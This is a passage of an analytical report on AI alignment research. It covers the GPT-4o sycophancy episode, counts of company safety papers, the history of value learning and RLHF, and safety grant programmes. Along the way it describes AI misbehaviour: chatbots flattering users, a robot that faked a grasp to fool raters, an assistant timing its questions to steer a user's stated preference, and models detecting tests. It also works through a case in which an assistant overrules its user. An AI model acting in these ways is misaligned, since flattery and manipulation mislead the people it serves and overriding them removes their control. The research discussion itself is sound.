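The law may force companies to do some of this work. In August 2026 the European Union brought ChatGPT under the strictest tier of its Digital Services Act and gave OpenAI four months to comply. The rules require the company to identify and reduce risks to users' physical and mental well-being.

### Bad incentives or a bad measurement?

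On the more forgiving reading of the GPT-4o case, OpenAI made an ordinary measurement error. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so training on these ratings was sensible. The formal tests looked good, and the problem appeared only when several changes were combined. OpenAI reversed the update within days and publicly explained the mistake in more detail than most companies would. It also lost standing with its users, which suggests that obvious flattery is bad for business and that the market can correct it.

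Goldman quotes two researchers who support part of this reading. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford considers sycophancy an industry-wide problem and says that solving it would take substantial changes in training. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says that it is extremely hard to align a model to precisely the values one wants. He also warns that training against flattery may only teach a model not to flatter when it would be obvious. If he is right, market pressure will correct obvious flattery but not the subtler kind.

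Georgetown Law's brief leans towards incentives as the explanation. It lists the departure of many safety researchers from OpenAI in the year before the update, cuts to safety testing time, and the removal of mass manipulation from the risks that OpenAI checks before a release. This background is relevant but does not explain much about HH. The staff responsible for the model's tone noticed that something was wrong, but they lacked the authority to stop the release and had no number to weigh against the A/B test results.

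That missing number is the best evidence for the incentive reading. OpenAI had tracked ChatGPT usage by the hour, day, week and month since early 2023, but it had never built a test for sycophancy, even though its own rules prohibited it, a competitor already measured it, and its own staff had discussed it. A random error could just as well have made the model too blunt, but this one went in the direction that raised usage. It got through because the company watched usage closely without measuring flattery, and that could have happened without anyone at OpenAI wanting a sycophantic model.

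The two readings also differ on what should happen once a company knows about the fault. If poor measurement was the only cause, better tests should have fixed it. To some extent they did, since GPT-5 was less flattering and OpenAI released it despite losing some popularity. But the company also kept GG until August to preserve its gains in coding, and it responded to complaints about the colder model by setting a target for daily users. A measurement error explains the last week of April quite well, but not the decision to keep GG for so long.

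Neither reading depends much on research budgets. OpenAI already had people studying emotional reliance, and its testers' warning cost it nothing extra. A larger budget would have helped only if some of it had paid for a test that could block a launch. OpenAI has since promised such tests. To judge whether they work, outsiders would need to know of a case in which the company held back a model for flattering people even though it had won its A/B test.

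## Publication counts: what AI companies study

The GPT-4o update shows how one company handled its evidence over a few months. Counts of published papers show less about any single decision but cover far more research. They show which topics companies write about most, so they mainly help assess the complaint that companies study the wrong questions.

### Eighty papers from three companies

The most detailed count of company safety research, by Delaney and colleagues, ends in July 2024. That is old for a field that changes so quickly, but later counts are less informative about human feedback.

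The researchers searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a preprint server, for papers on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. A preprint qualified only if its title contained certain safety terms and its first author worked at one of the three companies. They then assigned each paper to one category based on its title and abstract. Because companies don't publish all their research, they also assessed what companies stand to gain or lose from each topic, as summarised in the last column of the table.

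| Topic | Papers | Commercial reasons for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 19 | Attracts technical staff, but could bring stricter rules closer |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Prevents embarrassing failures and opens high-stakes markets |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Satisfies regulators, preferably with tests the company designed |
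| Power-seeking | 3 | Limits on it could make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more reliable, but some of the work is very theoretical |
| Safety by design | 2 | Takes years and is unlikely to improve current products |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and safety cases |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave) | 1 | Could alarm the public and create legal liability |
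| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Makes agents work together better, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Has little publicity value |

Delaney and colleagues consider three incentives: gaining a reputation for safety, which attracts customers and skilled staff, complying with regulation, and improving the product. Research on human feedback does well on all three, since RLHF makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or explain how to commit a crime, and much better at working out what a user is asking for. Research on model organisms does badly on all three. A company that deliberately trains a deceptive model to study it may frighten the public and give regulators a reason to act. If one of its products later fails, a court may also be more likely to find the company negligent, because there is proof that it knew of the danger.

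Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour human feedback methods that are ready to use, such as RLHF, over those that still need years of research, because the pay-offs are quicker and more likely. This matches the economic argument that firms neglect basic research, but the count does not test that expectation, since they do not report how many of the 31 papers fall into each group.

### What "human feedback" covers

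Much of the research in the 39% share concerns scalable oversight, so the figure doesn't prove that companies care a great deal about what people want. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work becomes harder for people to judge as the systems improve. A rater can tell whether a joke is funny, but few raters can tell whether a 10,000-line program has a security flaw.

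Delaney and colleagues describe several methods for this. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, so the developer needs fewer human ratings. In debate, two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments and a person picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person works with many copies of a trusted model, and the developer trains a stronger model to imitate the team. Researchers have also tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, to simulate people supervising machines that outperform them.

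The category's stated aim is to train systems to make decisions that people would approve of if they knew all the relevant details, which sounds a lot like reflective preference. In most of these methods, though, the missing details concern the answer itself, such as whether the code works. The midnight user from the start of this report can already judge her fan theory well. She does not know how she will feel after a month of short nights, and a debate between two chatbots about the theory will not provide that information.

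The count provides almost no evidence about how much research companies do on users' long-term welfare. None of its categories covers that subject, but Delaney and colleagues counted only research on large-scale risks. They left out company papers about removing personal data from models, for example, because these have less to do with such risks. They would probably have left out a study of whether chatbots make people lonely for the same reason.

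### Missing papers

Delaney and colleagues issued a correction in September 2024 because a fault in the code had excluded some relevant papers from the first version. The corrected text still gives the number of interpretability papers as 19 in most places but 17 in one passage, and the 17 looks like a leftover from the first version.

Stein-Perlman (2024), in a short post titled *IAPS* after the think tank that produced the count, calls paper counts crude because they ignore quality and sometimes miss valuable work that isn't a paper. In the comments, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote that the data missed about half of his company's interpretability research from the period. He listed three missing papers, two blog posts similar in quality to some Anthropic posts that had been counted, and two more papers that would count under a broad definition. He also complained that the human feedback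 category was very broad, covering practically any paper that mentioned aligning a model after its initial training.

Oscar Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had neither the right words in their titles nor a link from the company's website. He declined to add them because adding papers for only one company would have been inconsistent. That is a fair reason, but the count still partly measures how companies title their papers and run their websites.

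Adding all seven omitted items would raise the total from 80 to 87 and lower the share of human feedback from 39% to 36%, but it would still be the largest category. The exact percentage is not very reliable, though, because nobody has checked the other categories as closely as Conmy checked his own.

### How far incentives explain the pattern

The largest category has the clearest commercial benefits, and most topics with few or no papers offer companies little, as one would expect if incentives steer the research. But Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out the values of the companies' staff and leaders, which they found hard to translate into predictions, and those values seem necessary to explain some of the results.

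Interpretability is the best example, since it is the second-largest category even though its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers mentioned in the passage with the older total. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than incentives that all three companies share. Anthropic's researchers also pioneered model organisms, despite the reputational and legal risks.

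The analysis is also loose enough to fit more than one outcome. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more research on control, meaning methods that keep a model from causing harm even if it tries to, once outsiders showed that these methods work. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post asked why they had not listed control among the neglected topics, since companies had published nothing on it and seemed to have few reasons to start. Delaney and colleagues had argued that control does not conflict with companies' interests, which is a weak basis for predicting that companies will study it more.

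Delaney and colleagues did not apply their analysis to research on users' long-term welfare, but the same three incentives suggest that companies would be slow to do it. The reputational benefit is small as long as outsiders cannot compare how users of different chatbots fare. Regulation could encourage or discourage the research. Companies might worry that better interpretability tools would encourage governments to require explanations of a model's decisions, and a reliable measure of emotional dependence could likewise become the basis of a rule about it. As for usefulness, a year-long study cannot improve a model that the company will replace in six months, although it could improve a later one.

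### Research before and after release

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied a broader set of papers in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Their data include 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the earlier three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, including research on products already in use. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they gave each one a share, so the counts below include fractions of papers.

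Safety research made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. But the companies' safety research concentrated on training and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company papers, and 6% of university papers, dealt with certain high-risk uses and effects, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion.

Converting their counts into rates makes it easier to compare the two groups. The table shows four of their eight topics.

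| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, which makes commercial sense because customers notice when a chatbot cites a court case that doesn't exist. They wrote about misinformation only a third as often. A customer who receives a false story may never find out, and much of the harm falls on other people.

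The last row matters most for value learning, and it doesn't fit the commercial explanation so well. Companies and universities both hardly studied how chatbots affect people's behaviour. Their rates are nearly equal, and Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction or on the relationships that people form with chatbots. University researchers do not lose money when people use chatbots less, so their neglect must have another cause. Chatbots had been popular for only about two years when the data ended, and long studies take time. Outsiders also lack the usage logs they would need. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies can see how millions of people use their products, while independent researchers depend on incident reports and a few public collections of chats.

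The keywords for behaviour also make this row less reliable than it looks. They included "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward-hacking". "Reward-hacking" usually refers to a model exploiting a flaw in its training, which need not involve users. The list had no term for loneliness, emotional dependence or well-being, so the search could easily have missed the month-long trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The true numbers may be higher for both groups.

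Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on both commercial incentives and an outlook among AI safety researchers that they call "x-risk" ideology. On this view, the model itself is the danger, because a future system might act on its own with catastrophic results. Researchers who believe this will study models in the laboratory and pay less attention to how ordinary products affect ordinary users. If Strauss and colleagues are right, some of the neglect comes from people who are very worried about AI and would study the same things at a non-profit.

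Their project receives philanthropic funding to address the harms of unrestrained commercialisation, so they had some reason to look for gaps. But they published their code and data, so others can check the keywords.

### Less publishing, or less research?

Strauss and colleagues also found signs that less AI research was published in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a Financial Times report that the company was holding back papers to protect its competitive position, and suggest that its growing responsibility for the Gemini chatbot also contributed. But publications also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities have little reason to hide their findings from competitors, so some of the decline may be an artifact of the database rather than a result of secrecy.

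Selective publication can distort a count of topics, just as it distorts the public record of social media platforms. If a company does 100 studies on human feedback and 50 on users' welfare, but publishes only 50 of the first group and 5 of the second, the ratio of published papers will be ten to one, although the ratio of studies was two to one.

Delaney and colleagues note that the effect varies by topic. They think robustness may be less neglected than it looks, because a paper on how to defend a model can also teach people how to attack it. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish. Their argument about liability suggests that companies would be especially reluctant to release findings of harm to users, so publication counts are likely to understate research on such harm more than research on most other topics.

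### Different definitions, different totals

Later figures confirm that safety research as a whole has grown quickly. A language model classified the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, and labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences.

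These figures separate two topics that Delaney and colleagues combined. Training models to behave as intended accounts for 457 papers and scalable oversight for 164. If the 31 company papers on human feedback divided in the same proportion, about 23 would concern training and 8 would concern supervision of hard tasks. This split is only illustrative, because the conference papers are not all from companies. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on 107, 74 and 51 of the conference papers, so the three companies contributed to at most about a tenth of them.

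Interpretability is the largest of the 17 categories, with 657 papers. The welfare of AI systems has its own category, with two papers, but the welfare of the people who use them does not. Studies of user welfare would have to appear under another heading or, more likely, outside AI safety altogether. Many such studies also appear in psychology and medical journals, which a count of machine learning conferences excludes.

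Older figures show how much publication counts depend on what is included. *The state of global AI safety research*, a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimates that researchers released about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The conference figures for 2019 to 2022 include just 114. ETO searched a much larger body of literature and included topics such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which the conference classification put elsewhere. Neither total is wrong, so critics who want the field to look tiny and companies that want it to look large can each cite a legitimate figure.

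### Papers on values that do not define values

Counting by topic also assumes that papers with the same label study the same thing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examines how 94 influential papers on value alignment use the word "values". Most do not define it. They rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in, which can reduce a complicated, culturally specific idea to a choice between two answers. Google lists the review among its research publications, so at least one large company gives some space to criticism of the standard approach.

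A paper can be useful without defining values. An engineer can make RLHF cheaper without a theory of the good life, but readers shouldn't treat the result as evidence that a model shares people's values. Ahmed and colleagues also warn that developers increasingly replace human raters with synthetic data and with models that judge other models, which could leave people fewer ways to contest the values in a system. The number of papers on human feedback could then keep growing even as people provide less of that feedback.

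*Values in science and AI alignment research*, an unreviewed manuscript by the philosopher Dung, gives the example of a well-known Anthropic paper on RLHF in which paid raters decided what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The researchers acknowledged that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help to settle how an AI system should behave, but considered the raters' judgements sufficient for their technical purposes. Dung objects that the technical result depends on how those words are defined. Long, careful answers may help people more than they realise, yet receive lower ratings because they take effort to read. If so, a model that looks well aligned from its ratings is less helpful than it seems, and claims about how easy it is to align a model are too optimistic.

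### Asking different people, and asking them later

Companies have tried to learn more about what people value than they can from ratings alone. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. The same year, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. In 2025 Meta released its Community Alignment data, for which more than 3,000 people in five countries made about 200,000 comparisons of AI answers.

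These projects improve on ordinary ratings by reaching people whom developers would not normally ask, which matters if the usual raters have unusual tastes. The projects on principles also ask about general rules instead of single answers. Someone who votes in the afternoon for a chatbot that respects people's bedtimes is in a better position to judge than someone who wants to keep chatting at midnight. But a vote, like a comparison of two answers, still records a stated preference at one moment. To learn whether people were right about what would help them, a company has to ask them again after they have used the product for a while.

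This is the central complaint of Denton and colleagues at Google, who call the problem "alignment myopia" and review its possible harms in four areas of life.

| Area | What people may like at once | What they may lose over time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Faster work and less effort | Critical thinking and the chance to learn a skill |
| Relationships | Company and social advice | Patience with disagreement and compromise |
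| Emotions | Comfort at any hour | The ability to cope without the chatbot |
| Identity and agency | Confidence and a place to explore | Trust in their own judgement |

A rating can capture everything in the middle column but almost nothing in the last. The same is true of constitutional AI, according to Denton and colleagues. It depends less on ratings but still judges answers mostly one at a time. For example, a principle against flattery can catch a fawning reply but may miss a hundred reasonable replies that together lead someone to stop asking her friends for advice.

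Denton and colleagues also fear that chatbot developers will follow social media platforms in treating retention as a measure of long-term value. They want developers to collect signals across whole conversations and over months or years, and to state whose welfare a model serves, over what period, and by what standard.

Denton and colleagues are more open about the practical obstacles than most critics of this kind. Diaries and surveys that follow the same people for months are hard to run on a large scale. When someone becomes lonelier, researchers struggle to tell which of the chatbot's behaviors caused it, because so much else happens in a person's life. The results also tend to arrive after the developer has finished the model. They also accept that a company could become paternalistic by training for what it considers good for people, and that training methods are only one cause of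 the harms they discuss.

Denton and colleagues report no new experiment, and the evidence they review is uneven. Some comes from controlled trials, but the claims about society as a whole are often other scholars' predictions. In their view, researchers in several fields have begun to measure long-term effects, but this evidence rarely influences how developers train and test their models. This is a different shortage from the one that paper counts suggest. If they are right, more studies will do little good until somebody turns the results into training objectives. They do not say whether Google has done so for its own models.

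### Do commercial values distort the research?

Dung argues more generally that companies' interests improperly shape alignment research. He starts from the idea that some sciences depend on value judgements more than others. A science depends on them most when errors are likely and have serious consequences for society, and when its central claims mix facts with judgements. "This drug lowers blood pressure" is close to a factual claim, whereas "this model is aligned" also implies that the model behaves as it should. Alignment research therefore depends strongly on value judgements.

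This need not be a fault, as long as researchers state their value judgements and let others examine them. Dung thinks alignment researchers usually do neither. In the experimental studies he discusses, no abstract describes any assumption as an ethical one. He also thinks the problem is worse because a few profit-seeking companies do most of the leading research. They could practise "alignment washing", doing alignment research to improve their image while avoiding approaches that would improve safety but hurt business. They might also distort the priorities of the whole field, as tobacco companies did when they selectively funded researchers who denied that smoking causes cancer.

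The paper counts partly support this. Companies published most on the topic that improves their products and very little on the topic most likely to embarrass them. They also wrote more than universities about faults that customers notice, and less about misinformation. Ahmed and colleagues found a lack of definitions, which fits Dung's complaint about hidden value judgements, although their review is not limited to company papers.

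Other results count against alignment washing as a general description. Strauss and colleagues list Anthropic papers from 2022 and 2023 which found that people and reward models sometimes prefer flattering answers to correct ones. A company that cared only about its image would probably not have published evidence of a serious flaw in its main training method. The companies also did more than the universities to draw attention to this topic. Their six papers on behaviour had 581 citations in total, compared with 198 for the universities' 16.

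The similar rates of behavioural research at companies and universities could mean that commercial interests make little difference. But the rates would also be similar if companies set the agenda for the whole field, as Dung fears, and university researchers copied their priorities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each collected more citations for safety research than any of the six universities, so university researchers read company papers and could be influenced by them. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether universities study different questions when they have their own funding and data.

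The comparison with tobacco also goes further than the evidence. Tobacco companies paid for research that supported a false claim, while the paper counts can at most show which topics AI companies avoid. Dung gives no example of an AI company funding alignment research the way tobacco companies funded theirs. He also does not want AI companies to stop funding this research, because they would probably spend the money on making their systems more powerful. He proposes more public funding, explicit statements of value judgements, and panels of citizens who would examine those judgements with expert help. These proposals are sensible even if alignment washing is rare, since a company can make a questionable value judgement without meaning to mislead.

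### What a paper count leaves out

Papers differ enormously in cost. Suppose a company publishes 30 papers on ratings that cost $200,000 each, and one paper on a year-long study of long-term effects on its users that cost $10 million. The study takes up $10 million of the $16 million budget but accounts for only 3% of the papers, so a count would make long-term effects look like a minor concern. A count can also overstate how much a company spends on a topic, because the company can turn one cheap experiment into three papers.

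Even the companies' budgets would not show whether $6 million is too much to spend on ratings or $10 million is too little to spend on a long study, because underinvestment depends on how much the research benefits everyone.

Quality is no easier to measure. Strauss and colleagues use citations as a measure of influence, but their dataset lists none for the paper that introduced OpenAI's version of RLHF to a wide audience, although that paper has about 13,000. Including them would raise OpenAI's citation total for generative AI research by nearly three-quarters. Citation counts also favour methods that other developers can use. A careful trial that finds no harm from a chatbot may give a regulator the evidence it needs but attract little notice from engineers.

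Counts are most useful for comparing how much companies publish on different topics, provided that the gap is too large for a few missing papers to explain. The gap between 31 papers on human feedback and one on model organisms is large enough, but the gap between the 0.39% of company papers and the 0.45% of university papers that cover behaviour is not. Human feedback is too broad a category to show how much companies study value learning. Recording who judges whether an answer was good, and how long after the answer they judge it, would be more informative. Most papers report both in their methods, so a researcher could re-sort the 31 papers in days.

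## What safety-focused groups study and fund

AI companies publish little about how their products affect people over months. Safety-focused groups have nothing to sell, but effects such as lost sleep have never been their main concern. They took up value learning, in some cases years before it had much commercial use, because they feared that a very capable machine would pursue the wrong goal. Their agendas and grants still reflect that priority.

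### Value learning before chatbots

Soares wrote his paper on value learning for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. The paper completed a set of six reports on the institute's research agenda, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). Value learning was a small part of that agenda. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein spend about six pages on designing reliable agents, including topics such as decision theory, and about two on specifying values.

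MIRI's next agenda was closer to the machine learning of its day. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine asking a machine for a cure for Parkinson's disease. It might plan to cover the world with robotic laboratories, which would find the cure but wreck the biosphere. When researchers try to formalise the obvious fix, adding "without doing anything drastic", they usually end up rewarding some other behaviour that nobody wanted.

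In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) pointed out that a system that learns values already has some, and these can give it a reason to manipulate what it learns. Suppose an assistant earns 8 points for satisfying a user who wants late chats and 3 for satisfying one who wants to sleep, and it takes her answer to a single question as her preference. If it asks at midnight, there is a 90% chance that she will choose to chat, so it can expect 7.5 points. If it asks at noon, the chance is 20% and it can expect only 4, so it will ask at midnight. Armstrong showed how to remove this incentive completely in systems that assign probabilities to different possible goals, though he warned that this design may be too restrictive. A company that decides when to survey its customers has the same incentive, but no theorem shows how to remove it there.

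### A machine that is unsure what you want

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, made value learning central to its work. That year Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a machine receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. The machine therefore has to learn what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she does what is best for her. In the cooperative version, she might act less efficiently to teach the machine, for example by slowing down at a difficult step while cooking.

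In 2017 the same researchers used this idea to examine when a machine would let a person switch it off. Their reasoning also applies to the midnight user. Suppose her assistant can lock the app at midnight, and the available evidence gives a 60% chance that the lock is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Locking without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant announces the lock and lets her cancel it, and she cancels only when it would be bad for her, the average is 6. An assistant whose only goal is to serve her should leave her in control, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

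This depends on her making good decisions. If she cancels half of the locks that would have helped her, asking is worth 3, which is still better than locking without asking. If she cancels 80% of them, asking is worth 1.2, and the assistant should overrule her. The assistant therefore needs to know how often she makes mistakes, but Mindermann and Armstrong proved that it cannot learn this from her behaviour alone. The argument also assumes that the assistant gains nothing when she stays up, and a company that profits from long conversations may build an assistant that does.

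Some safety researchers did have such companies in mind. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), another paper from Berkeley, describes recommendation systems as perhaps the clearest example of harm from a badly specified goal. It contrasts the engagement figures these systems optimise with "time-well-spent, truthfulness, and cohesion", and attributes some of the clickbait, addiction and polarisation online to the difference.

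### The case for narrow value learning

Christiano thought that researchers who wanted to control powerful AI had dismissed narrow value learning too quickly. On Arbital, he argued that it might even be enough. If machines reliably helped people with their short-term goals, people could use them to make and carry out very sophisticated plans. Designers could also define an outcome's value by how good a person would judge it to be after long deliberation with such help, which is nearly the same as reflective preference.

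In 2018 Rohin Shah, then at CHAI, collected the arguments on both sides in a series of posts. One of them, *What is narrow value learning?*, adds that ambitious value learning is so hard partly because people have not yet developed criteria for judging situations that nobody has faced.

Most people already know how to judge a short night, so safety researchers had good arguments for studying the kind of value learning that ordinary customers need. This work produced a method for learning from raters.

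### How RLHF became a product

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, about 900 times in less than an hour. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices instead of writing a formula for a good backflip. In another test, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers therefore knew from the start that their method rewards what looks right to a rater.

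A year later, DeepMind researchers based a research agenda on the method. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) addresses how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user’s intentions".

OpenAI then applied RLHF to language models. An early version, from 2019, wrote summaries mostly by copying sentences from the article, and its developers suspected that busy raters had treated copying as a sign of accuracy. In 2022 the company reported that raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. This gave companies a strong commercial reason to use RLHF, because smaller models cost less to run. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, released late that year, and its competitors adopted RLHF too.

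One can see the early work on RLHF as a public good. People worried about future AI paid for the first experiments and published them, and this work improved products that hundreds of millions of people use. But DeepMind's agenda was about feedback from users, who might at least know how things turned out for them, while companies relied heavily on paid raters who never met those users. It is also unclear how much RLHF's existence depended on safety researchers. Online shops had learned from customers' ratings for years, and someone in the industry would probably have tried the same with a chatbot.

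### "Industry will do it anyway"

The possibility that industry would develop preference learning without help became an argument for leaving the field. In 2020 Andrew Critch, a researcher at CHAI, rated areas of AI research by how much they would help prevent human extinction. He rated preference learning low, partly because he expected industry to develop it anyway.

The value of a donation depends partly on how much sooner it makes the research happen. Suppose that learning what raters like is worth 10 units a year to the world, and that companies would work it out a year later anyway. A donor who pays for it now adds 10 units. Research on how to contain an untrustworthy machine might be worth only 3 units a year, but if companies would not do it for a decade, the same donation adds 30. A donor can therefore be right to fund containment and leave the more valuable topic to companies.

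A reader commenting on the ratings asked whether Critch's scepticism extended to long-term preferences and preferences on reflection, which hardly anyone was studying at the time. The reader could accept that other incentives would produce ordinary preference learning by default, but argued that a system that captured preferences on reflection could help people solve many other problems, including some that Critch rated highly.

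I think the reader found the weak point. If knowledge of reflective preferences is worth 10 a year and companies would also take a decade to produce it, a donation adds 100. Critch's forecast was right about immediate approval, which companies now study on a large scale. It has been much less accurate about benefits that take months to appear, as one would expect if companies can keep too little of the gain. Some groups treated this forecast about one kind of preference learning as a reason to neglect the whole subject.

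### Intentions first

Many safety researchers have another reason to put value learning second. As Soares pointed out, a machine can understand what people value without acting on it, and language models have made the understanding look easier than many people expected. A chatbot can already explain sensibly why someone might regret a late night. On this view, the urgent task is to build systems that do what their operators intend and let people correct them, because people could then fix a mistake about values that might be permanent in a machine that resists correction.

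This order of work seems sensible for someone who fears losing control of a superintelligent machine. It helps less with an assistant that people already use, because even an assistant that follows instructions perfectly needs a rule for choosing between what the midnight user said on Sunday and what she asks for now.

Value learning may also be necessary for control. A reply in the discussion of *New year, new research agenda post* describes a system whose model of people assumes that nobody can manipulate them. If the system maximises what people want according to this model, it will become extremely manipulative. When people rate a deception highly, it treats the rating as proof that they love being deceived. The writer concedes that value learning is a slow, speculative approach. If superintelligence were very close, he would rather "try to put humans in control" and hope for the best.

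### Are values too hard to specify?

Other researchers turned to other approaches because of the impossibility results and the years without a working method for ambitious value learning. Two responses aim to narrow the problem.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, rejects the goal of finding one function that describes everything a person wants. It proposes aligning each system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected help set. We can say what makes a good nurse, for example, without a complete theory of a patient's values. A standard for assistants could likewise include respect for limits that users set for themselves. But someone has to negotiate these standards, and a company that sells assistants will have strong views about what they should include.

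The Meaning Alignment Institute, a small non-profit, has asked people about their values directly. In 2024 its researchers used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about how an AI should answer difficult requests, such as one for advice about an abortion. The interviews were meant to identify the value behind each person's opinion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined the judgements into a map. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well.

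This answers the objection that values are too vague to collect. It does not show that the collected values are the right ones, because participants judged wisdom in the abstract and nobody later checked how advice based on those values worked out for anyone.

### Where the grants go

The largest recent grant programme with detailed public records is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 teams applied, 101 reached the shortlist, and 60 won grants. The grants totalled £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

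According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the programme aims to find out how to stop AI systems from endangering "our collective security" even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Value learning qualifies if it serves either goal. Many of the alignment questions in the original call concern scalable oversight and debate, but UK AISI warned applicants not to rank topics by the number of questions listed, because that number mostly reflected what its own teams had worked on.

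The topic closest to value learning is in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, which covers how to correct the systematic errors of human raters. One proposal is to give more weight to confident raters. Suppose two raters are each 55% sure that answer A is better, and a third is 95% sure that B is. A majority vote would pick A, but if the raters judge independently and their confidence is accurate, the odds are about 13 to 1 that B is better. Applicants could also study whether raters do better with more time to reflect, or after discussing the question with one another.

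All of this assumes that every answer has a true quality, which someone could in theory know, and that the model knows more about the task than the raters do. Both assumptions fit computer code but fit the midnight chat poorly, because the user is the expert on the fan theories she enjoys, and whether another one is good for her depends partly on what she would want on reflection. People who enjoy flattery may also be very confident in their ratings. Still, AISI says that an answer's quality may lie in its consequences, which would include a bad night's sleep, so a determined applicant could have made a case for funding research on such chats.

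A few projects come closer to value learning. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes one called *(Mis)aligned Preferences*, which will study what data a system needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Economists at Yale and MIT will model how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. Two other economists won a grant for work on trust between people and AI, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

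Of the other four projects that AISI or the winners' institutions describe, one at the ELLIS Institute examines whether models can detect that someone is testing them. The other three cover the reliability of a model's reasoning, the mathematics of its training, and how training might produce a catastrophically misaligned system. In total, one of the seven described projects is directly about human preferences and two more touch on them. These seven are not a random sample of the 60, so the share among all 60 could be higher or lower.

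AISI had planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year.

Private funders, too, have favoured topics other than value learning. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that the funder spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder.) In February 2025, Open Philanthropy called for proposals in 21 research areas, with about $40 million available. Most of these areas concerned hidden misbehaviour, attacks on models and how models work inside. The closest to value learning was how models learn to exploit human overseers' mistakes.

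The AI Safety Fund is in a different category because it works with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents, none of which is about what people value.

Some of the most relevant grants come from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a general science funder. *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment* received $599,969 to examine how current methods interpret people's choices and which errors they ignore. *Responsiveness to Heterogeneous Preferences in AI Alignment and Deployment* received $598,252 to study what goes wrong when developers assume that all users want the same thing. Neither project has to explain how it would prevent a catastrophe,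 which may be why they can study what a preference is.

### What researchers work on

Grants show only part of the effort, since many safety researchers have salaried jobs. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work on each agenda and lists some of the year's publications.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Publications listed |
|---|---|---|
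| Adjusting model behaviour, including RLHF | More than 500 | 16 on methods used after initial training |
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's activity into concepts) | 50–100 | 44 |
| Safer reinforcement learning | 20–70 | 11 |
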